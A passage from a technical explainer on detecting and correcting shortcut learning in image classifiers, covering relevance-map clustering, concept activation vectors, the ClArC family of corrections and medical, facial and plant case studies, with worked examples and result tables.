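Anders and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 with several of the artefacts they had found by clustering. They inserted one artefact at a time into every validation image from 100 ImageNet classes. For example, they added the garbage-truck watermark to images of pandas and espresso makers. They compared the model's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals.

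Accuracy collapsed with the jigsaw cutting pattern and fell clearly with the Chinese characters from the carton images. It hardly changed with the yellow watermark from the garbage trucks, a result the researchers call "somewhat surprising". The garbage-truck cluster lay far from the other maps of its class, and its maps were bright on the watermark. A cluster can therefore stand out even when the feature it highlights has little influence on the network's answers.

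The Latin watermark on cartons and the rounded corners on shawl pictures also had little effect. Anders and colleagues point out that both are small and near the edge of the image. The Latin watermark also appears in many classes, and cropping during training may often have removed it. Only a few shawl pictures have rounded corners.

Accuracy is a fairly insensitive measure because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If the yellow watermark is only enough to decide between a garbage truck and a similar lorry, it will not make the classifier label a panda as a garbage truck. Recording the "garbage truck" score for each image would be a more sensitive test.

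The jigsaw result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. The pattern is also what makes a picture look like a jigsaw puzzle, so classifying a panda image with the pattern as a puzzle is not unreasonable.

### Turning a cluster into a direction

Some features have no standard form to paste. Mannequin heads differ in pose and position across shawl pictures, as do bare chests in the swimming-trunks class. For these features, Anders and colleagues use the activations at one layer of the network. An image's activations at that layer define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in that space that separates images with a given feature from images without it.

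The usual way to find a CAV is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the feature from images without it, then scale the classifier's weights to length 1. Images inside the cluster serve as examples with the feature, and other images of the same class serve as examples without it. This avoids labeling thousands of images by hand, but Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy does not reliably produce accurate labels when a feature is complex or a group is very small.

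Delzer and Bender explain that both sets should come from the same class, because otherwise the vector also includes the difference between classes. Suppose a layer of the fox classifier outputs only two numbers. The first is positive for foxes and negative for badgers, and the second measures lettering. A typical fox with a logo is at (2, 4), a fox without one at (2, 0), and a badger without one at (−1, 0). Subtracting the fox without a logo from the fox with one gives (0, 4), or (0, 1) when scaled to length 1, which represents only lettering. Subtracting the badger instead gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled, which mixes lettering with the difference between foxes and badgers.

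Even with the right images, the weights of a linear classifier can point the wrong way, because the direction that best separates two groups is not always the direction from one group to the other (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023, *From Hope to Safety*). For example, suppose one unit responds to the logo and to brightness, and another responds only to brightness. Subtracting the second unit from the first detects the logo best, so the weights are (1, −1). But adding a logo changes only the first unit, which is the direction (1, 0).

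Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and the labels. With two groups, this has the same direction as the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. To compare the methods, they added artefacts to images and measured how the activations of VGG-16 changed. The cosine similarity with the average change, where 1 means the same direction, was over 0.9 for the covariance vectors and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers.

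A user who cannot plant the artefact can still check what the vector responds to. Anders and colleagues cut the network off after the chosen layer, put the linear classifier on top and computed relevance maps for its score. For the mannequin-head vector, the maps highlighted both the head and the shawl when the vector came from layer 4, but almost only the head when it came from layer 10. Such maps can reveal a bad vector, but in Dreyer and colleagues' tests, poorly aligned vectors often had sensible maps too.

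Sometimes the images in a cluster cannot yield a vector that represents only the suspected shortcut. All the shawl pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue shawl, so comparing them with other images could not isolate the corners. When Anders and colleagues tried to remove the corners at layer 10, the blue shawl lost most of the relevance instead.

### Spreading the artefact over every class

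The most obvious correction is to delete the affected images and retrain the network, but that would discard 900 of the 1,000 fox photographs, and training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives, which they call *class artefact compensation* (ClArC).

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of all classes and continues training. Once the logo is as common in badger images as in fox images, it no longer predicts the class, and the network has to use other features.

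Anders and colleagues first tried this with the coloured digits from their check of the separability score, where each network saw colour on only one digit during training. When they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to 10%, the score for giving the same answer every time. They then continued the training with a fifth of the images of every digit coloured. Afterwards, all the networks scored about 99% on the coloured test images, nearly as well as on the ordinary ones.

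On ImageNet, they continued training for ten rounds and compared the result with a network that had ten more rounds on unaltered images. Accuracy on images with the jigsaw pattern recovered to about 50%. It improved clearly with the Chinese characters, slightly with the mannequin head, and little or not at all with the artefacts that had hardly affected it before. The correction did reduce the relevance on the garbage-truck watermark in the heatmaps, even though it barely changed accuracy.

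Accuracy on the original images did not visibly decline, which is reassuring for the 100 classes as a whole but is weak evidence about jigsaw puzzles. Overall accuracy would have dropped by only one percentage point even if the corrected network had failed on every puzzle.

A-ClArC also works with a CAV, which the developer mixes into the activations of some of the images during training. Only the layers after that point may change, because if the earlier layers changed too, the network could represent the artefact in a different direction and the vector would no longer match it. The best layer depends on the artefact. The jigsaw pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input, and the mannequin head at layer 10.

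### Projecting the artefact away

The projective version, P-ClArC, leaves the weights alone and inserts one extra step after the chosen layer:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the image's list of activations, v is the CAV with length 1, and z is the average list of activations for images in the class that lack the artefact. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The first term removes the part of x along v, and the second adds back the average amount for images without the artefact.

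For example, a badger with a logo is at x = (−1, 4). With v = (0, 1), the first term keeps the −1 and sets the 4 to zero. The average fox without a logo is z = (2, 0), which has no lettering, so the second term adds nothing. The result is (−1, 0), the position of a badger without a logo. If the rest of the network outputs "fox" when the two numbers add up to more than zero and "badger" otherwise, the sum falls from 3 to −1 and the output changes from "fox" to "badger".

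But with the mixed vector, v = (0.6, 0.8), a badger without a logo, at (−1, 0), has a first term of (−0.64, 0.48) and a second term of (0.72, 0.96). They add up to (0.08, 1.44), so the network now classifies the badger as a fox.

| Photograph | Before | After, with v = (0, 1) | After, with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, no logo | (2, 0), fox | (2, 0), fox | (2, 0), fox |
| Fox with logo | (2, 4), fox | (2, 0), fox | (0.08, 1.44), fox |
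| Badger, no logo | (−1, 0), badger | (−1, 0), badger | (0.08, 1.44), fox |
| Badger with logo | (−1, 4), fox | (−1, 0), badger | (−1.84, 2.88), fox |

With the mixed vector, the network classifies every image as a fox, because the projection removed much of the information that separated foxes from badgers. P-ClArC works as intended only if all the other information the network needs lies in directions orthogonal to v, and if images without the artefact all have about the same value along v. Anders and colleagues call the first condition a strong assumption.

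The projection is quick to apply and easy to undo, but it does not let the network learn better features. Anders and colleagues therefore do not expect it to improve generalisation. They think its strength is that it gives a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the artefact. That seems slightly too modest, since the projection can correct predictions for images of badgers with logos when the vector is good.

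### The mannequin head, and a partly circular test

A generic mannequin head can't be pasted into an image, so Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on this artefact by adding the CAV to the activations of every validation image from 100 classes, then applying the projection. The table shows the average output for each image's true class and for "stole", the shawl class in which the mannequins occur. They divided each image's outputs by the largest absolute value among them, so the maximum is 1.

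| Activations at layer 4 | True class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| With the vector added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| With the vector added, then projected | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The recovery in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems. The projection removes any multiple of v added to the activations, because (I − vvᵀ)v = v − v = 0. It would therefore undo this kind of tampering for any direction, even a meaningless one. Anders and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network that classifies skin photographs. At the input layer, where the vector did not represent the artefact, the projection still raised the average probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.97 originally. They acknowledge that the recovery alone is not sufficient evidence.

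The second row is more informative, because it shows that the network associates this direction with shawls. But at layer 4 the vector highlighted the shawl as well as the mannequin head, and a vector that partly represents shawls would raise the "stole" score. At layer 10, where the vector highlighted only the head, adding it did not raise "stole" above the true class. Some of the effect at layer 4 may therefore have come from the shawl.

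Tests that add the artefact to the pixels avoid the circularity. When Anders and colleagues coloured the test digits, networks with P-ClArC did better than the original networks, while projecting along random vectors made accuracy much worse. Relevance maps of unaltered shawl pictures also support the method, because the mannequin head lost relevance after the projection at layer 10.

### Penalising sensitivity to the vector

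Dreyer and colleagues' method, *Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC), retrains the later layers with a penalty for responding to the artefact. For each image, the penalty is

L = (∇f(a) · v)²

where a is the image's list of activations and f is the output that the rest of the network computes from it. The product of the gradient ∇f(a) and v gives the change in the output for a small step in the direction of the artefact. Training then minimises the usual error plus this penalty, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly it counts.

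In the fox example, the output is the sum of the two numbers, so the gradient is (1, 1). With v = (0, 1), the product and the penalty are both 1. If training reduces the weight on lettering to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01. The badger with a logo then scores −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the network correctly classifies it as a badger.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the three corrections on ImageNet networks that they had trained to associate a timestamp with the tench, a fish. The numbers are the percentages of test images that each network classified correctly, first without timestamps and then with a timestamp on every image:

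| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 / 43.5 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 |
| P-ClArC | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 74.1 / 54.6 |
| A-ClArC | 67.7 / 60.9 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 71.4 / 69.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.5 / 62.6 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 73.9 / 70.8 |

RR-ClArC was the most consistent. P-ClArC matched it on VGG-16 but barely helped EfficientNet-B0, so the projection's results on one network may not predict how well it works on another.

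The timestamp was a stronger cue than most natural artefacts, though. Besides stamping half of the tench images, the researchers stamped 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled them "tench". This added about as many mislabelled tench images as there were real ones and made the timestamp partly a backdoor.

The timestamps were in the pixels, which matters for two reasons. First, a gradient describes only tiny changes, so a network could respond little to a slight increase along v but still respond to a complete timestamp. Second, measuring the remaining sensitivity along v would bring back the circularity, because training reduced that same sensitivity. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) instead measures sensitivity along the true direction of change, which it finds by comparing each image's activations with and without the artefact.

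RR-ClArC can also target a single class. A timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench, but a network needs similar features to recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes like digital clock because they suppress the timestamp for every class. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the RR-ClArC penalty only to the "tench" output, accuracy on these other classes held up. For VGG-16, the penalty made training about 20% slower.

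### Correcting only some images

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the projection but applies it only when a condition holds. Its example is a network that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles have stripes, so removing the hurdle direction from every image may also make zebras harder to recognise. The paper's method, *Reactive ClArC* (R-ClArC), first runs the network normally, then repeats the later layers with the projection if the condition is met. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class linked to the artefact, that a detector finds the artefact in the image, or that both are true.

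They tested it on networks that classify photographs of skin lesions, where reflections, plasters and skin markings predict some classes. The first number in each pair is accuracy on photographs without these artefacts, and the second is accuracy on a separate test in which every photograph had an added reflection.

| When the projection applies | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
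| Never | 79.5 / 20.1 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 63.8 / 56.8 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Linked class predicted | 78.2 / 47.7 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artefact detected | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 79.2 / 27.4 | 83.0 / 50.3 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Projecting every image lowered performance by between 16 and 34 percentage points on the photographs without artefacts, and the selective versions recovered most or all of this loss. The recovery is partly expected, since most of those photographs no longer go through the projection. When the artefact was present, conditioning the projection on the predicted class helped all three networks considerably. Using the detector alone left ResNet-18 slightly worse than no correction, and requiring both conditions improved it by only 0.2 points. Bareeva and colleagues note that the conditions are not always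 accurate, so the correction sometimes fails to start when it is needed.

Selective correction also cannot repair a bad vector. With the mixed vector from the fox example, an ordinary badger would no longer be misclassified, because the network initially predicts "badger", which doesn't trigger the projection. But the badger with a logo would still go through the faulty projection and be classified as a fox.

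Bareeva and colleagues examined why the projection does so much damage. Photographs without reflections varied considerably in their values along the reflection's direction, and those with pale skin or white patches had particularly high values. If the direction represented only the reflection, these values would all be about the same. The projection therefore also removes information about pale skin and white patches, which may well matter for the diagnosis.

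Removing artefact directions from every image does more damage as the number of artefacts grows. Bareeva and colleagues planted ten artefacts in computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of bird. Removing all ten directions from every image lowered VGG-16's accuracy on pictures without artefacts from 91.8% to 4.6%, which is worse than guessing. When they removed a direction only after the model predicted the class linked to that artefact, accuracy stayed at 91.8%.

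Another approach is to make the vector itself more specific. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, by Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), computes the vectors of many features together and penalises any pair that is not at right angles. They tested this on a network that detects blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without.

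The ordinary timestamp vector also responded to the box. Projecting along it helped only slightly when every image had a timestamp, and accuracy on images without artefacts dropped sharply. The vector trained to be at right angles to the others did well in both tests. However, Erogullari and colleagues had labels for 40 facial attributes as well as for the timestamp and the box. A developer who has found a cluster of logos usually has labels only for that feature, so they don't know which other directions the vector should be at right angles to.

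## Shortcuts found in medical, facial and plant images

Removing a shortcut matters most when a wrong answer could harm someone, as in medical diagnosis. Researchers have clustered the relevance maps of classifiers for skin photographs, X-rays, brain scans and diseased leaves. Recognising a shortcut in such images often takes a specialist. In several of the best-known cases, people had already found the shortcut without clustering.

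### Coloured plasters beside harmless moles

ISIC 2019 is a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Some show a coloured plaster next to the lesion, and all of these belong to the class of harmless moles. A classifier that uses the plaster as evidence for "mole" could miss a cancer that has a plaster next to it.

Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 on this collection and reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out photographs. The plasters were already a known problem, so the researchers used them to test the projective correction, P-ClArC, rather than clustering. When they added the concept activation vector for plasters to the activations at layer 10, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11 (apparently counting only lesions other than moles), and the average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection reversed nearly all of this, but as with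 the mannequin head, it would have done so for any vector they had added.

The heatmaps of unaltered photographs are more informative, though they cover only three photographs. At layer 10 the vector responded to the plasters, and after the projection relevance moved from the plasters to the moles. At layer 4 the vector also responded partly to the moles, and some of them lost relevance too.

*Reveal to Revise* tested the effect of real plasters. Its researchers found the plasters both by concept relevance propagation and by clustering inner-layer relevances. They then cut plasters out of the affected photographs and pasted them into other test photographs. Besides P-ClArC and A-ClArC, they tried an older correction called *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), which penalises a network during training if its output is sensitive to pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. The numbers are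 the percentages of photographs that each network classified correctly, first without and then with pasted plasters:

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 / 71.5 | 83.3 / 76.8 | 85.4 / 80.1 |
| RRR | 78.0 / 74.4 | 83.4 / 77.1 | 84.6 / 80.1 |
| P-ClArC | 80.3 / 73.0 | 82.5 / 75.9 | 85.5 / 80.4 |
| A-ClArC | 78.4 / 73.1 | 81.1 / 76.2 | 84.9 / 80.1 |

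The plasters lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected networks by between 5 and 9 percentage points. Some of this loss may be unrelated to the shortcut, because a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion. No correction recovered more than 3 points. In VGG-16, RRR reduced the share of relevance on the plasters from 45.5% to 14.3%, so the heatmaps improved much more than the predictions.

The researchers also corrected VGG-16 for three artefacts in turn: pen marks on the skin, plasters and rulers. After the first round, the plot of the clustered relevances still had an isolated group of photographs with plasters, which dispersed after the second round. Running the clustering again is therefore a convenient way to check a correction, but a developer should also measure accuracy, because it changed little here.

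### Shirt collars as a cue to gender

Adience is a collection of face photographs labeled "male" or "female". Shirt collars are common in the photographs of men and rare in those of women. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network that classified 94.02% of the test faces correctly but used collars as evidence for "male". They did not use clustering in this case. Earlier work with LRP had identified some of the biases in Adience, and they picked male faces with and without collars by hand to compute the vector.

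Adding the collar vector at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then lowered it to 0.40, below where it started. Anders and colleagues suggest that either the network relies heavily on collars or the vector also contains other features common among men. The heatmaps support the second explanation, since the vector also responded to uncovered ears.

The vector worked less well on women because it came only from photographs of men. It misidentified a pearl necklace as a collar, and the projection did not reliably reduce the relevance of women's real collars. This is a serious weakness because women with collars are the people the shortcut harms.

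The projection at layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women. It also introduced errors for 0.4% of the correctly classified men and 0.9% of the correctly classified women. Overall accuracy fell because many more people had been classified correctly than incorrectly. For example, with 500 men, 500 women and 30 mistakes in each group, the projection would correct about three mistakes and introduce about six. A developer might accept a small loss of accuracy for fairer predictions, but the mixed results for women make that hard to justify here.

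### The agar under diseased leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe a shortcut in a plant disease classifier in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They sprayed sugar beet plants with a fungus that causes leaf spot, then cut discs 2 cm wide from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. Other discs came from healthy plants. About half of the discs from infected plants had visible spots.

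Schramowski and colleagues trained one network on ordinary colour images and another on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, including some people cannot see. The colour network classified about 89% of the images correctly and the hyperspectral network 99%. The researchers found 99% suspicious for such a difficult task.

They computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images, applied spectral clustering and drew the maps with t-SNE. The hyperspectral network used large areas of the leaf for healthy discs, but it used the agar for infected discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected discs reflected light differently. Because the network generally used the agar for infected discs, a few individual maps would probably have revealed the shortcut too, so clustering mainly showed how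 consistent it was.

A plant biologist then decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers made a mask of the leaf in each image and retrained the networks with RRR applied to the last convolutional layer. They had no test images without the agar problem, so they replaced the background in the hyperspectral test images with a constant value.

| Test images | Before feedback | After feedback |
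|---|---|---|
| Colour, unaltered | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of the whole image as background | 50% | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%. The original network must have learned something about the leaves as well as the agar, because it still scored 81% in the second-to-last row, where every image had the same average background and the agar could no longer distinguish healthy from infected discs. The last row alone would suggest that it had learned only the agar, but the unusual background in that test may have pushed it towards the same answer every time.

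After the feedback, a new cluster analysis showed that the hyperspectral network used the leaf for both classes, often focusing on individual spots. It could still recognise infected discs without visible spots. The colour network never fully stopped using the background. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the corrected hyperspectral network relies mainly on light outside the visible range, which the colour network does not receive.

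They also retrained a VGG-16 network that recognised five classes of PASCAL VOC photographs and had learned to use the tag on horse photographs. The feedback removed the tag from the heatmaps, while test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected when the test photographs of horses also have tags, since the network can no longer use them.

### Which medical artefacts formed clusters

Pahde and colleagues applied clustering to three collections of medical images: ISIC 2019, HyperKvasir (views of the digestive tract) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). Some of the artefacts were already in the images, and the researchers planted others. They clustered inner-layer relevances separately for each class:

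| Class | Artefact | Origin | Result of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Ruler | Real | Separate group |
| Harmless mole | Plaster | Real | Separate group |
| Benign keratosis (a harmless growth) | Reflection | Real | Separate group |
| Benign keratosis | Pen marks on the skin | Real | Separate group |
| Melanoma | Black circle | Planted in 20% | Separate group |
| No digestive disease | Insertion tube | Real | Group within the main cloud |
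| Digestive disease | Timestamp | Planted in 10% | Separate group |
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | Real | Separate group |
| Enlarged heart | Extra brightness | Planted in 10% | Separate group |

This is a good result for clustering, but the researchers knew which artefacts to look for, so it is unclear how many of the groups someone without this knowledge would have noticed. Earlier studies had described the artefacts in the skin photographs, and other researchers had already labelled the X-rays that showed pacemakers. The insertion tube would have been especially easy to miss, because its images did not stand apart from the rest. The closest thing to a new discovery was a second group of melanoma photographs with a different kind of black circle, which may have been in the original images.

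When Pahde and colleagues added the planted artefacts to every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 87% to 28% on skin lesions, from 97% to 60% on the digestive tract and from 81% to 42% on chest X-rays. Brightening the X-rays raised the rate of false alarms for an enlarged heart from 9% to 73%. The selective projection raised accuracy on the altered images to 60%, 92% and 76%, without reducing accuracy on the unaltered images. They did not run the same test for pacemakers or insertion tubes, so the evidence that the networks depend on these artefacts is weaker.

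A few known affected images can help find others. Pahde and colleagues computed a concept activation vector for pacemakers and ranked other X-rays by how far their activations lay in that direction. The ranking had an AUC of 0.98 at the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16, compared with 0.70 at the fourth. Some of the highest-ranking X-rays without a pacemaker label did show a pacemaker that the labellers had missed.

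Clustering missed one real artefact in *Reveal to Revise*. The networks estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays on which radiologists had placed a lead letter "L" to mark the side of the body. Because the images are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and a network can use its size to estimate age. The researchers found this shortcut by looking at what individual channels responded to, but no cluster matched it, possibly because the letter's relative size changes gradually with age, which would produce a continuous spread of maps instead of a separate group.

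### Chest X-ray shortcuts found in other ways

In the best-known example of a shortcut in medical imaging, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise the hospital system that had taken the image, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Pahde and colleagues cite this as an example of shortcut learning. The original 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues compared how well a network performed at different hospitals, rather than clustering relevance maps.

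Covering part of the image can also reveal a shortcut. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a study in which some networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays equally well when the lungs were hidden. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because signs of the disease would appear in the lungs. The test does not show which part of the remaining image the networks used, but a heatmap could help identify it.

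*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) clusters the X-rays themselves rather than their heatmaps. Despite the similar name, its "spectral" analysis measures how much of each image consists of coarse shapes and how much of fine detail, then groups images with a similar balance. The classifiers performed differently from group to group, and some small groups with unusual detail also had unusual results. This can help a hospital identify images on which a classifier may be unreliable, but it does not show what the classifier relied on.

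### Text and logos in foundation models

A *foundation model* is a network that developers adapt to many tasks after it has been trained on a very large and varied collection of data. If it has learned a shortcut, the classifiers built on it can inherit it. Kauffmann and colleagues found that a COVID-19 classifier built on the foundation model PubMedCLIP relied on text annotations (*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

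They did not cluster heatmaps. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. *BiLRP*, an extension of LRP, divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number for image x, and ⊗ means multiplying every relevance score in the first map by every score in the second. Suppose each of two X-rays has only one number. The first X-ray's number is 4, of which LRP assigns 3 to the text and 1 to the lungs. The second's is 2, all from the text. The similarity is 4 × 2 = 8, of which 6 comes from matching text with text and 2 from matching the first X-ray's lungs with the second's text.

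For the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, most of the similarity came from text in both images. This supports their explanation for the classifier's 40% false alarm rate on the GitHub images. However, the test set included only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19, so the rate comes from ten mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

They found a similar problem in the general-purpose model CLIP, which treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the bottom left corner. Anders and colleagues had found the garbage-truck watermark by clustering, but it barely affected their network's accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues measured its effect on classifiers for eight kinds of truck by adding a logo to every test image:

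| Model | Original images | With logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary classifier trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only the unmodified CLIP lost much accuracy, probably because text in an image often helps it match the image with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to recognise different crops of the same image. But they focused on the people in pictures of fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes, accuracy at telling 16 kinds of fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

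BiLRP has the same problem as individual heatmaps, because someone has to choose which pairs to examine. The 535 GitHub X-rays alone form 142,845 pairs. Clustering the explanations might help find recurring patterns, but Kauffmann and colleagues' main analysis relies on selected examples and accuracy tests.

### When an apparent artefact carries real information

Pahde and colleagues warn that an unusual cluster may represent a medically valid strategy that the network rarely uses. For example, a small group of melanoma photographs could show a rare form of the disease, and removing the feature they share would make the classifier worse. A developer without medical training may not be able to tell such a strategy from a shortcut.

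The pacemaker does tell a classifier something about the patient, since people with pacemakers have had heart trouble and are more likely to have an enlarged heart. But it does not show how large the heart is, and a classifier that relies on it could miss an enlarged heart in a patient who has never been treated. Pen marks on the skin raise a similar problem. A dermatologist may mark a lesion for a medical reason, so the mark can reflect an expert's opinion, and a classifier meant to give an independent opinion should not simply copy it.

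The infected leaves might also have changed the agar beneath them, which would make its colour a real sign of infection in that laboratory. The biologist could still reject this cue, because a classifier used in a field has to work on leaves without agar.

Even specialists can find the decision hard with brain scans. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. Skull-stripping is a routine step in which software removes everything outside the brain. They trained networks on scans with and without this step, and on black-and-white versions that kept shapes but removed the shades of grey inside the brain.

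| Scans | Original shades | Black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 81.6% |

These are the accuracies for the strictest of three black-and-white thresholds. Removing the shades of grey made no difference once the skull had been removed, so the network did not need the texture of the brain. The average heatmaps highlighted the brain's outline. The researchers also clustered the heatmaps, but the black-and-white scans provide the clearest evidence.

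The researchers describe the outline as a shortcut that skull-stripping introduces. However, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, doctors use brain volume in diagnosis, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage. The network may have learned a legitimate sign of the disease, quirks in how the software cuts out the brain, or both. Testing the same network on scans stripped by different software might help distinguish these explanations.

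The same group used SpRAy more directly in a second study, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). The scans measured a property closely related to iron in the brain's grey matter. In people with Alzheimer's disease, iron often builds up in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. One network, trained on skull-stripped scans, reached 77.0% accuracy. Another, trained on whole-head scans with a penalty for placing relevance outside the brain, reached 75.9%.

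Before clustering, the researchers also warped the relevance maps to fit a standard brain, so that each position corresponded to the same part of the brain in every map. The first network's groups then merged, which suggests that they had mostly reflected differences in brain size and position. The second network's maps formed one group of only patients, one of mostly healthy people and one mixed group. Its maps highlighted the basal ganglia, where a neurologist would expect patients to differ from healthy people.

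This is weaker evidence of a better strategy than it may seem. The researchers clustered heatmaps from patients and healthy people together, so the clusters may only reflect the diagnosis. They also used the z-plus rule, whose maps can depend very little on a network's upper layers. The second network's diagnoses were no more accurate than the first's, though its maps may look more sensible to a neurologist.

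## How reliably clustering finds a shortcut

In most of the medical studies, the researchers already knew which plaster, ruler or pacemaker they hoped to see in a cluster, so their successes are little evidence of how often clustering misses a shortcut. To measure that, researchers need to know exactly which images contain the shortcut feature and have separate evidence that the classifier learned to use it. A test with coloured digits gave fairly good results, but an April 2026 study with much smaller groups of images gave far worse ones.

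### Ten networks and their coloured digits

Anders and colleagues ran the first test on the coloured digits they had used to check the separability score. For each of ten networks, a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. They linked each relevance map of that digit to its four nearest neighbours, kept two coordinates per map and divided the maps into two clusters.

The heatmaps of coloured and white images moved to opposite ends of the plot for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, but not for 8. The colour clearly misled the networks for all seven digits except 1, so clustering detected five of the six learned shortcuts.

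Finding the shortcut in five of six networks is encouraging, but with so few networks the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36% and almost 100%. The task was also easier than a real audit. A fifth of one digit's images is a large group, more than a thousand pictures. The researchers asked for two clusters because they knew there were two kinds of image, and they kept the maps' colour channels separate because they knew colour mattered. Someone who added the channels together, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, might have found fewer of the shortcuts.

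The networks for 2 and 4 hardly learned the colour, and their maps did not split, although the coloured digits stood out just as much in the images. If the maps had highlighted whatever was conspicuous, as in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps for these two digits should have split as well.

### A test with ten images per group

Delzer and Bender wanted to know whether clustering can supply *group labels*, which record an image's class and whether the shortcut feature is present. The fox and badger photographs, for example, have four groups: foxes with a logo, foxes without one, badgers with a logo and badgers without one. Many correction methods need these labels, but few real datasets come with them.

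The two researchers used five datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (computer-generated) | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast of the hospital's equipment |
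| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class lacked it, so ten images in each class broke the pattern. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature but only ten images of the other class did. Follicles had too few images for this, so they kept its natural imbalance.

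They trained one ResNet-18 network from scratch on each version, using 800 images for training and 200 validation images for choosing between settings. A small group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

Ordinary accuracy is misleading with such unbalanced groups, so Delzer and Bender report two other measures. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, and *worst group accuracy* is the lowest of the four. A classifier that relied only on the logo would be right about every fox with a logo and every badger without one, and wrong about all the others. Its average group accuracy would be 50% and its worst group accuracy 0%, however few images were in the groups it got wrong.

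Several of the trained networks relied almost entirely on the shortcut. On the symmetric Squares data, validation accuracy was 97.5%, but on new images the average group accuracy was 51.1% and the worst group accuracy was 1.8%. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, validation accuracy was 99.0% and average group accuracy was 55.3%. The networks for blond hair relied less on their shortcut, with average group accuracies of 72.7% and 76.2%, probably because gender is harder to recognise than a bright background.

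### How many images the clusters got right

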